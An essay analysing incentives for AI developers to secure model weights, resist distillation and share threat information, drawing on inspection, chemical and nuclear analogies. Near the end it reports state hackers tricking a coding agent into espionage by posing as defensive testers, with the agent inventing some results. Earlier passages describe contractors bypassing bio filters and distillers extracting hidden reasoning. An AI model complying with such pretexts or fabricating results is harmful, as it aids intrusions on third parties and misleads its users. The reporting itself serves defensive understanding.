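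Several comparisons suggest that vehicle-testing stations became more lenient because they were competing for customers. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also didn't raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. The effect appeared only in cars from before the 2001 model year, on which a mechanic could more easily hide a fault. New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within a year, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones.

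New York punished inspection stations that cheated. In 2010 it audited every station at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, stations with more competitors passed more cars.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

The public blamed all chemical companies for the accidents of a few. The worst accident, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each member set its own targets and graded its own progress, with no requirement for outside checks. When two business economists studied the results, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

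King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data cover 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, non-members increased their annual rate of emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar factories. That gap is no longer significant when King and Lenox look only at changes within each company, but this method reveals little here because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The programme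 may therefore have done no harm, but there is no sign that it made members cleaner.

King and Lenox's explanation is that a code without penalties attracts companies that need a better reputation. When a careless company signs the same principles as a careful one, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart. By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of who complies.

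### Nuclear power before and after competition

Nuclear operators faced such a threat. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews how its members run their plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

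INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which can close a plant. INPO has twice given the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees's book is a case study of one organisation, so it cannot separate INPO's influence from other changes after Three Mile Island. INPO also had an easier task than Responsible Care because it had fewer companies to watch and regulation limited competition between them.

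That protection ended for many plants around 2000, when utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. The remaining reactors stayed with utilities whose prices the government regulates. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed in the two groups, which controls for industry-wide trends. The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such incidents are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The sold plants also produced more electricity.

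Hausman suggests that competition made accidents more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs little to run once built, and at market prices every hour of operation brings a large profit. A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run would lose $480,000 each day it is idle. A regulated utility could pass more of its costs on to customers, so it had less reason to prevent a long shutdown.

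In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) questioned the size of the improvement. They corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of research on emergency shutdowns, and found much smaller effects. The effect was no longer significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The more cautious reading is that competition did not make the plants measurably less safe, contrary to the expectation that owners would cut corners.

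Even this evidence has limits, because no one can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly from small incidents, and the law caps what an operator must pay if one occurs. Hausman also doubts that the result would hold with a weaker regulator, or at a plant about to close permanently, whose owner has no future profits to protect.

### How AI companies compare

Competition made vehicle testing stations lenient because their customers wanted leniency. AI customers want it for some practices but not others. A bank that sends its data to a developer's servers wants good security there, and the same defences can help protect the model weights. But a company that has to prove who owns it would rather buy from a supplier that doesn't ask, and an army may prefer a supplier that sets no limits on use. AI customers can also switch suppliers easily, as most drivers could switch stations. Competition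 is therefore more likely to weaken customer screening and limits on military use than the security of model weights.

The testing stations may be an even closer match for the outside evaluators that check AI models. A station inspects vehicles for the state but depends on drivers for business. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators have a similar reason to go easy on them, and more competition between evaluators could make this worse. The evaluator inside the company that Fudenberg and Koh suggest would be more credible if someone other than the company appointed it.

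On penalties, AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care programme because each company writes its own policy and largely judges its own compliance. The White House accord adds audits, but it is voluntary. Export controls are closer to the nuclear case because the government can punish sellers that break them. New York's experience suggests that such penalties work only if inspectors can detect violations. A chip seller that doesn't ask where its chips will end up may be as hard to catch as a mechanic who erases a fault code.

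A shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a common programme, but much less reason to do what it requires. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precaution costs one company $10 million and saves its industry $60 million in expected losses from public distrust. If the industry had 160 equal companies, about as many as Responsible Care had members in 1996, the company would get back only $375,000. If it had four, the company would get back $15 million, which is more than the precaution cost. The small number of frontier AI developers therefore helps. But the calculation assumes that an accident hurts every company equally, and people who use AI usually know whose model they are using. If they leave a developer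 after a scandal, its competitors may gain.

A company's financial health also matters for safety. Competition had its strongest effect on new testing stations, many of which soon closed, and Hausman worries about nuclear plants near closure. A developer running out of money has less future business to lose in an accident and more to gain from one quick success. Studying the average behaviour of the leading companies could therefore miss the greatest danger.

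The nuclear result depends on accidents interrupting income. Before a release, AI developers face the opposite situation, because safety tests delay sales. After a release, they could be more like reactor owners, since they have to pay for computing power whether or not customers use it. But the theft of model weights need not interrupt income, because the thief takes a copy and the developer can keep selling access.

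A regulator could change that by shutting a developer down temporarily after a theft. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, so ten days without sales would cost it about $1.8 billion. In the first section's example, $50 million a year of extra security lowered the chance of theft from 10% to 2% but was worth only $32 million to the developer. If each theft also led to a ten-day shutdown on that scale, the same security would save the developer another $147 million a year in expected losses, giving it good reason to pay for the security.

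## Protecting AI models from theft by foreign states

### What a thief could take

A foreign state can steal a finished AI model, which is a file of weights, or the knowledge of how to build one. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most powerful models now cost billions to train. Someone who has the weights pays only to run them, which RAND estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

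ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, points out that a thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards the developer applies to its customers. A developer may detect a government hacker who uses Claude or ChatGPT through an ordinary account, but it cannot monitor a copy running on an intelligence service's own servers.

The newest models may be especially attractive to spies. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten encryption, although American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A stolen model that could make such discoveries might let them read those messages soon.

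The other target is know-how, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers this target. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, two years of insights would let a developer reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. These insights would be most valuable to a country that is short of chips because of export controls.

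Technical insights are harder to guard than model weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few servers and let most staff use the model without access to the file, but an insight may be short enough to pass on in one conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain insights. The specialists they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely.

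The best-documented theft is of know-how. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while building AI companies in China. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*. The files are believed to have covered Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that the uploads began in May 2022, but Google did not detect unauthorised uploads until December 2023. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if Ding was there.

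### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attacker that a company's defences should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | Good industry practice throughout the company |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, programmes to detect insider threats, separate internal networks |
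| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable intelligence services | Systems cut off from outside networks, strict control of suppliers, very few people with access |
| SL5 | Those services' top-priority operations | Stricter forms of the same measures, probably with government help |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much the attacker wants the model. A developer needs SL4 if it is one of many targets on an intelligence service's list, and SL5 if a government prioritizes stealing its model above almost everything else.

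Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five attackers to know-how. A company can, for example, choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. They think a developer can reach level 3 for know-how and still work much like an ordinary company. At levels 4 and 5, it may need isolated buildings that block stray electronic signals, background checks to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

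Some of the cost of protecting models is in buildings. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, warned that dozens of data centres might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary security, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Gladstone's report uses a $2 billion data centre in an example of sabotage. Replacing twelve centres at that price would cost $24 billion, about 5% of what Anthropic has committed to spend before the end of 2030. This is only a rough guide, since a company would save money by building secure sites in the first place.

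The loss of research speed may matter more. Researchers in a company with strict internal divisions can't see each other's code or discuss a problem with whoever understands it. If this made them 10% slower, the company would fall about five weeks further behind every year. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a lead could disappear within two or three years.

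### Why a company may decline to pay

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a security measure costs a developer $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. A theft would cost the company $20 billion and the country, including the company, $200 billion. The drop of 2 percentage points saves the company an average of $0.4 billion a year and the country $4 billion. After the cost of the measure, the country gains $3 billion a year and the company loses $0.6 billion, so the company declines to adopt the measure, like the developer in the first section's example.

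Slower research makes the measure even less attractive to the company. Suppose that releasing its models later also costs the company $2 billion a year in profit, $1.8 billion of which goes to other American developers. The company's total cost rises to $3 billion, but the country's rises only to $1.2 billion, because profit that moves from one American company to another stays in the country. If every developer had to take the same measure, none would win customers because of the others' delays, and the cost to each would also be $1.2 billion.

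| Situation | Company's yearly cost | Company's net result | Country's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research doesn't slow | $1 billion | −$0.6 billion | +$3 billion |
| Research slows at one company | $3 billion | −$2.6 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| Research slows at every company (per company) | $1.2 billion | −$0.8 billion | +$2.8 billion |

A common rule therefore removes most of the cost of falling behind, but each company still pays more than it saves. A government that wanted the measure could require it or cover the difference with a subsidy. The subsidy would have to be more than $2.6 billion a year for a company acting alone, but only a little over $0.8 billion per company under a common rule.

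How much a country gains from one AI company's security measure depends on whether the thief gives up or steals from another company. If three developers have models of similar quality, a foreign intelligence service may turn to the least protected one, and the country pays for the security measure but still suffers the theft. One company's security helps the country most when its model is clearly better than its rivals' models or when its rivals are equally secure.

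### How secure the companies are in 2026

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

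Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to require the company's third set of protections, called ASL-3. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. Until then, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this stage came from many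 users getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public product than through theft. That may be right about biological weapons, but it doesn't address the case of a foreign state that wants the model for itself.

Both companies have since tightened their defences. OpenAI began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation. OpenAI restricted new algorithms to small groups of staff, which it calls "information tenting". Employees who worked on its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also moved much of its technology to systems disconnected from the internet and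 blocked other connections unless someone specifically approved them.

Anthropic took its most expensive known step in November 2026, when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

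In Gan's example with three companies, a six-week delay reduces a company's expected value by nearly 4%. Anthropic expects either a smaller loss or a large benefit in return. But Anthropic's delay also gave it time to work on aligning the model with human values, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have given up for security alone.

### Known incidents

The second *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Gladstone also heard from officials and data centre operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, but it didn't name the company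 or say publicly what was taken.

A more recent case involved access to a model rather than its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and that nobody took any weights. If contractors could do this unnoticed, a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to get in through such firms than through the company's own network.

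The Financial Times report in December contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. This offers limited reassurance, because a company may not notice that someone has copied a file, and neither a spy nor an embarrassed company has much reason to announce the theft. Anthropic (2026) classed unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident in a framework for legislation published in June. Requiring companies to report such incidents would at least reveal the thefts they notice.

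### How Anthropic's policy on SL4 changed

Before February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to stronger protections as its models became more capable, including security at about SL4 for some future models. This commitment was nominally independent of what competitors did, but Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

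In the February 24 version, SL4 appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. These recommendations apply to models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. It also aims to pursue ambitious research projects on defence against the best-resourced attackers, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had selected two and begun work on them by April.

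Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped to build stronger defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also wrote that SL5 isn't currently possible. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because it would then have to pay for very costly protections or pause.

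The argument about other developers is strongest when several companies have similar models, since a thief can then choose the weakest target. It is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because no rival has an equally good model to steal. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. The company promises to delay development if it has a model at the research-automation threshold, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' protections if every competitor with such a model can make a similar case. When the leading companies are close and some are careless, it makes no firm promise to reach SL4.

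Critics reply that a company can always convince itself that its case is strong. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. Others had already accused Anthropic of breaking a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of protections by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publicly defining the fourth. Anthropic answered that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the original scheme.

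Williams and Freund accept that the companies face a collective problem, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. This kind of promise would suit security well, because a company can guarantee how much it spends on protecting its models even though it can't be sure of stopping every foreign intelligence service.

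### Do companies already have enough reason to guard their weights?

One objection to the invented example is that it understates what a theft would cost the company. Weights are a developer's main product, so it should protect them without outside encouragement. The measure would pay for itself if a theft cost the company $50 billion rather than $20 billion, since 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it listed, so a theft that lowered its value by 2.5% would cost $50 billion.

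How much a theft would cost an AI company depends on what the thief does with the model. A Chinese developer that sold cheap access to a stolen copy could take the company's customers around the world. An intelligence service that used the model to break into computers would have no reason to sell access, so the company might never lose a customer, even though this kind of theft may be the most dangerous to a country.

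Stolen weights also lose commercial value quickly. Within half a year, a thief's customers could probably download a similar open-weight model for free. A developer that expects to replace the model by then has little reason to build defences that take years to finish. Know-how keeps its value for longer, since a good technique can improve many later models, but it is much harder to protect.

A company might also protect its models well to attract staff. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that competitors nearly always took an interest in the practice once they heard this from candidates they had lost. This is an executive's account of the company's own success, and strict security may not attract staff in the same way, because researchers who want to publish, travel and talk freely may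 prefer an employer with fewer rules.

The companies' behaviour gives the objection some support. OpenAI stepped up its security after a competitor had, in its view, copied its models, and Anthropic paid for restricted clusters though no law required it to. Commercial motives seem strong enough to bring a company close to SL3, which protects against criminals and ordinary thieves, but so far they haven't been enough to bring either company to SL4.

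### What governments could add

Companies may need more than money to reach the top security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at levels 4 and 5 might be impossible without a government, which can vet staff to its own standards. Rosen adds that companies would benefit from classified assessments of foreign threats and from the government's cybersecurity expertise. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, is working out how AI developers could reach level 5, the highest in RAND's framework. Early planning matters because secure buildings and reliable suppliers take years to arrange.

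Government vetting could also harm the companies. Many of the people who build AI models in the United States have Asian backgrounds, and Babel's summary mentions concern that fear of Chinese spies could increase xenophobia in American technology companies. Few people can build a leading model, so a company that excludes good researchers because of where they were born may lose more to its competitors than it would to spies.

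Other proposals would make security compulsory. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Amodei has asked Congress to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also proposes letting the authorities block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits, unless its safeguards improve to match.

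If such a rule covered security, it would change companies' incentives more than a subsidy would. In the invented example, a company that builds better defences falls behind. If companies needed those defences before they were allowed to train their next model, the company with the weakest security would have to wait.

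## Copying by foreign competitors and the sharing of threat information

A foreign competitor can copy part of what an AI model does through distillation, without stealing its weights. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Unlike an intelligence service, such a competitor tries to win the developer's customers, so the developer has a strong commercial reason to stop the copying.

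### How a model learns from another model's answers

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer collects questions with the teacher's answers, then adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. The steps a model writes out before answering are especially valuable because they show how it solves a problem. Companies usually hide most of these steps, so distillers look for other ways to get the model's reasoning. They may ask the model to grade other answers and explain its grades in detail, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

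Distillation is a normal part of AI development. Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* points out that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so a rival that does it anyway breaks a contract. But distillation is not in itself illegal, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and American export controls don't cover it, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes.

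Toner explains that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but the developer still needs its own chips, staff and methods.

Copying hurts American developers commercially because the copied models can be sold for much less than the originals. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites an estimate by American officials that copying costs Silicon Valley's AI developers billions of dollars in profit every year.

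The national security argument is that a distilled model learns the original model's skills but not its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the distilled model's weights, nobody can take them back. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The test can't show how much of K3's skill came from Fable.

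Suppose, using invented numbers, that copying costs a developer $500 million a year in lost sales and causes $300 million of damage to others. A defence that costs $100 million and prevents half of the copying would save the developer $250 million, so the developer would buy it out of self-interest. It would also prevent $150 million of damage to others. But part of the developer's loss is money saved by customers of the cheaper model, so a developer has reason to fight copying even when the copy endangers nobody.

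### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns about copying privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences.

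Anthropic followed on February 23 with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

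In a letter dated June 10, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
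| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Such copying is hard to spot one account at a time. During Alibaba's alleged 45-day campaign, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Chinese companies of copying, in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

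DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six accused companies immediately responded to the advisory.

China's commerce ministry replied within a day. It called the accusations baseless and accused the United States of double standards, since American companies also distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Chinese officials had been milder in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but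 made no concrete commitments, The Straits Times reports.

### How far the accusations hold up

Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, and some of it comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for the article in The Straits Times. In one, an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers describe using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. This confirms the practice, but the public has only the accusers' word for the fake accounts and the totals. SCSP, a think tank that is itself worried about the copying, acknowledges this in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

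The advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have made a mistake in an otherwise accurate document, and they may have evidence they can't publish, but outsiders can't check.

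The main dispute is over how much of China's progress comes from copying. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering and algorithms. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor.

Toner's view fits the public evidence better. SCSP reproduces an index of more than 50 benchmarks on which the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 points that November. The agencies describe several distillation campaigns during those months. Chinese developers might have fallen further behind without distillation, but it wasn't enough to keep the gap from growing.

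The accusers also have money at stake, because Chinese rivals give away models that compete with theirs. If Chinese progress depends on copying, the case for restricting these rivals is stronger. Anthropic, which supports chip export controls, argues that people wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that the controls don't work.

American developers trained their own models partly on text scraped from the internet, much of it without the writers' permission. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The developers' own scraping weakens their claim to be victims, but it doesn't make a copied model without safeguards any less dangerous. Sokhansanj (2026) offers a more useful challenge in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, arguing that policymakers should ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions on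 models.

### Why rivals warn each other

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and the others declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times. In March 2025 the Forum's members had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, which covers flaws in models, threats such as suspicious actors and their methods, and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a company may use what it receives only for safety and security.

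Companies could compare account details, network addresses and hashed prompts to find distillers, according to Just Security. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

These companies compete fiercely, but they share an interest in preventing distillation. No developer wants a distiller as a customer, because the fees are small compared with the sales it could lose to the copy. A model trained on Claude's answers also competes with GPT and Gemini. And a distiller, like a thief, can choose the least protected of several similar models, so each company benefits when its rivals defend themselves well.

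Suppose, using invented numbers, that three companies each detect 40% of the distillers who use their models, and that the same distillers use all three. If the companies share every warning and their detection methods work independently, a distiller escapes only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 60% × 60% × 60%, or about 22%. Each company then learns of about 78% of the distillers instead of 40%, while spending little more.

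Shared warnings can also keep a company from blocking legitimate customers. Suppose distillers run 25,000 fraudulent accounts among a developer's 10 million, and its filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and almost 100,000 legitimate ones. The agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If this developer did so without better evidence, most of the accounts receiving worse answers would belong to honest customers.

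### Free-riding, secrecy and competition law

Sharing can also tempt a company to rely on its rivals' work. Suppose undetected copying would cost each of the three companies $100 million a year, a detection team costs $20 million, and each distiller a company detects saves it a proportional share of the loss. A company working alone detects 40% of distillers with a team, which saves it $40 million. If its two rivals already share their warnings, it learns of 64% of distillers from them, and its own team adds only 14 percentage points, worth $14 million. That is less than the team costs, so the company does better without one, even though the team would save the three companies a total of $43 million.

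The Forum could limit warnings to members that contribute, but it would struggle to tell a company that searched carefully and found nothing from one that barely searched.

Some developers are outside the arrangement. Just Security notes that neither xAI nor any startup belongs to the Forum, though the agencies list xAI's Grok among the copied models. The Frontier Model Forum says in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that it intends to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

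Companies also have reasons to keep information to themselves. The Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly when members fear lawsuits, penalties or a competitive disadvantage. Details of suspicious traffic could reveal a developer's customers or detection methods, and distillers could study a published method to evade it.

Competition law limits agreements between rivals, and company lawyers are unsure where the limits lie. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what the law allows (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). According to Just Security, he also testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The cooperation reported in April was therefore quite narrow.

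Some disagree that antitrust law is an obstacle. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says it doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

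In 2014 the government assured companies that competition law shouldn't stop them from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote protections into law the following year. A bill introduced in July 2026 by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would do the same for AI security risks, including distillation by China. The Just Security article, written by contributors to the bill, argues that official guidance alone would not protect companies from private lawsuits. That is a good reason to protect technical warnings by law. The bill also covers agreements to delay releases, which need closer scrutiny because they restrict competition directly.

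### Reporting espionage by governments

Government hackers may pay for their accounts like other customers, and they mostly harm people and organizations other than the developer. The developer therefore has less reason to look for them than for distillers, and even less reason to tell the public about them.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government bodies. The hackers tricked the agent by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski say that outside analysts found the tools unsophisticated, and that the agent invented some results, so the hackers had to check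 its work.

Publishing such a report helps other companies recognise similar attacks and shows customers and governments that the company watches for misuse. It also advertises the company's product, since an agent that can do most of a spy's technical work can probably do a lot for a business. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that developers' announcements about dangerous models partly serve their need to raise money.

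But the company also admits that hackers got around its safeguards, and it may teach others how to avoid detection. Drawing attention to a model's dangers can lead the government to restrict it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported trigger was the kind of hacking ability that Anthropic had announced in Mythos.

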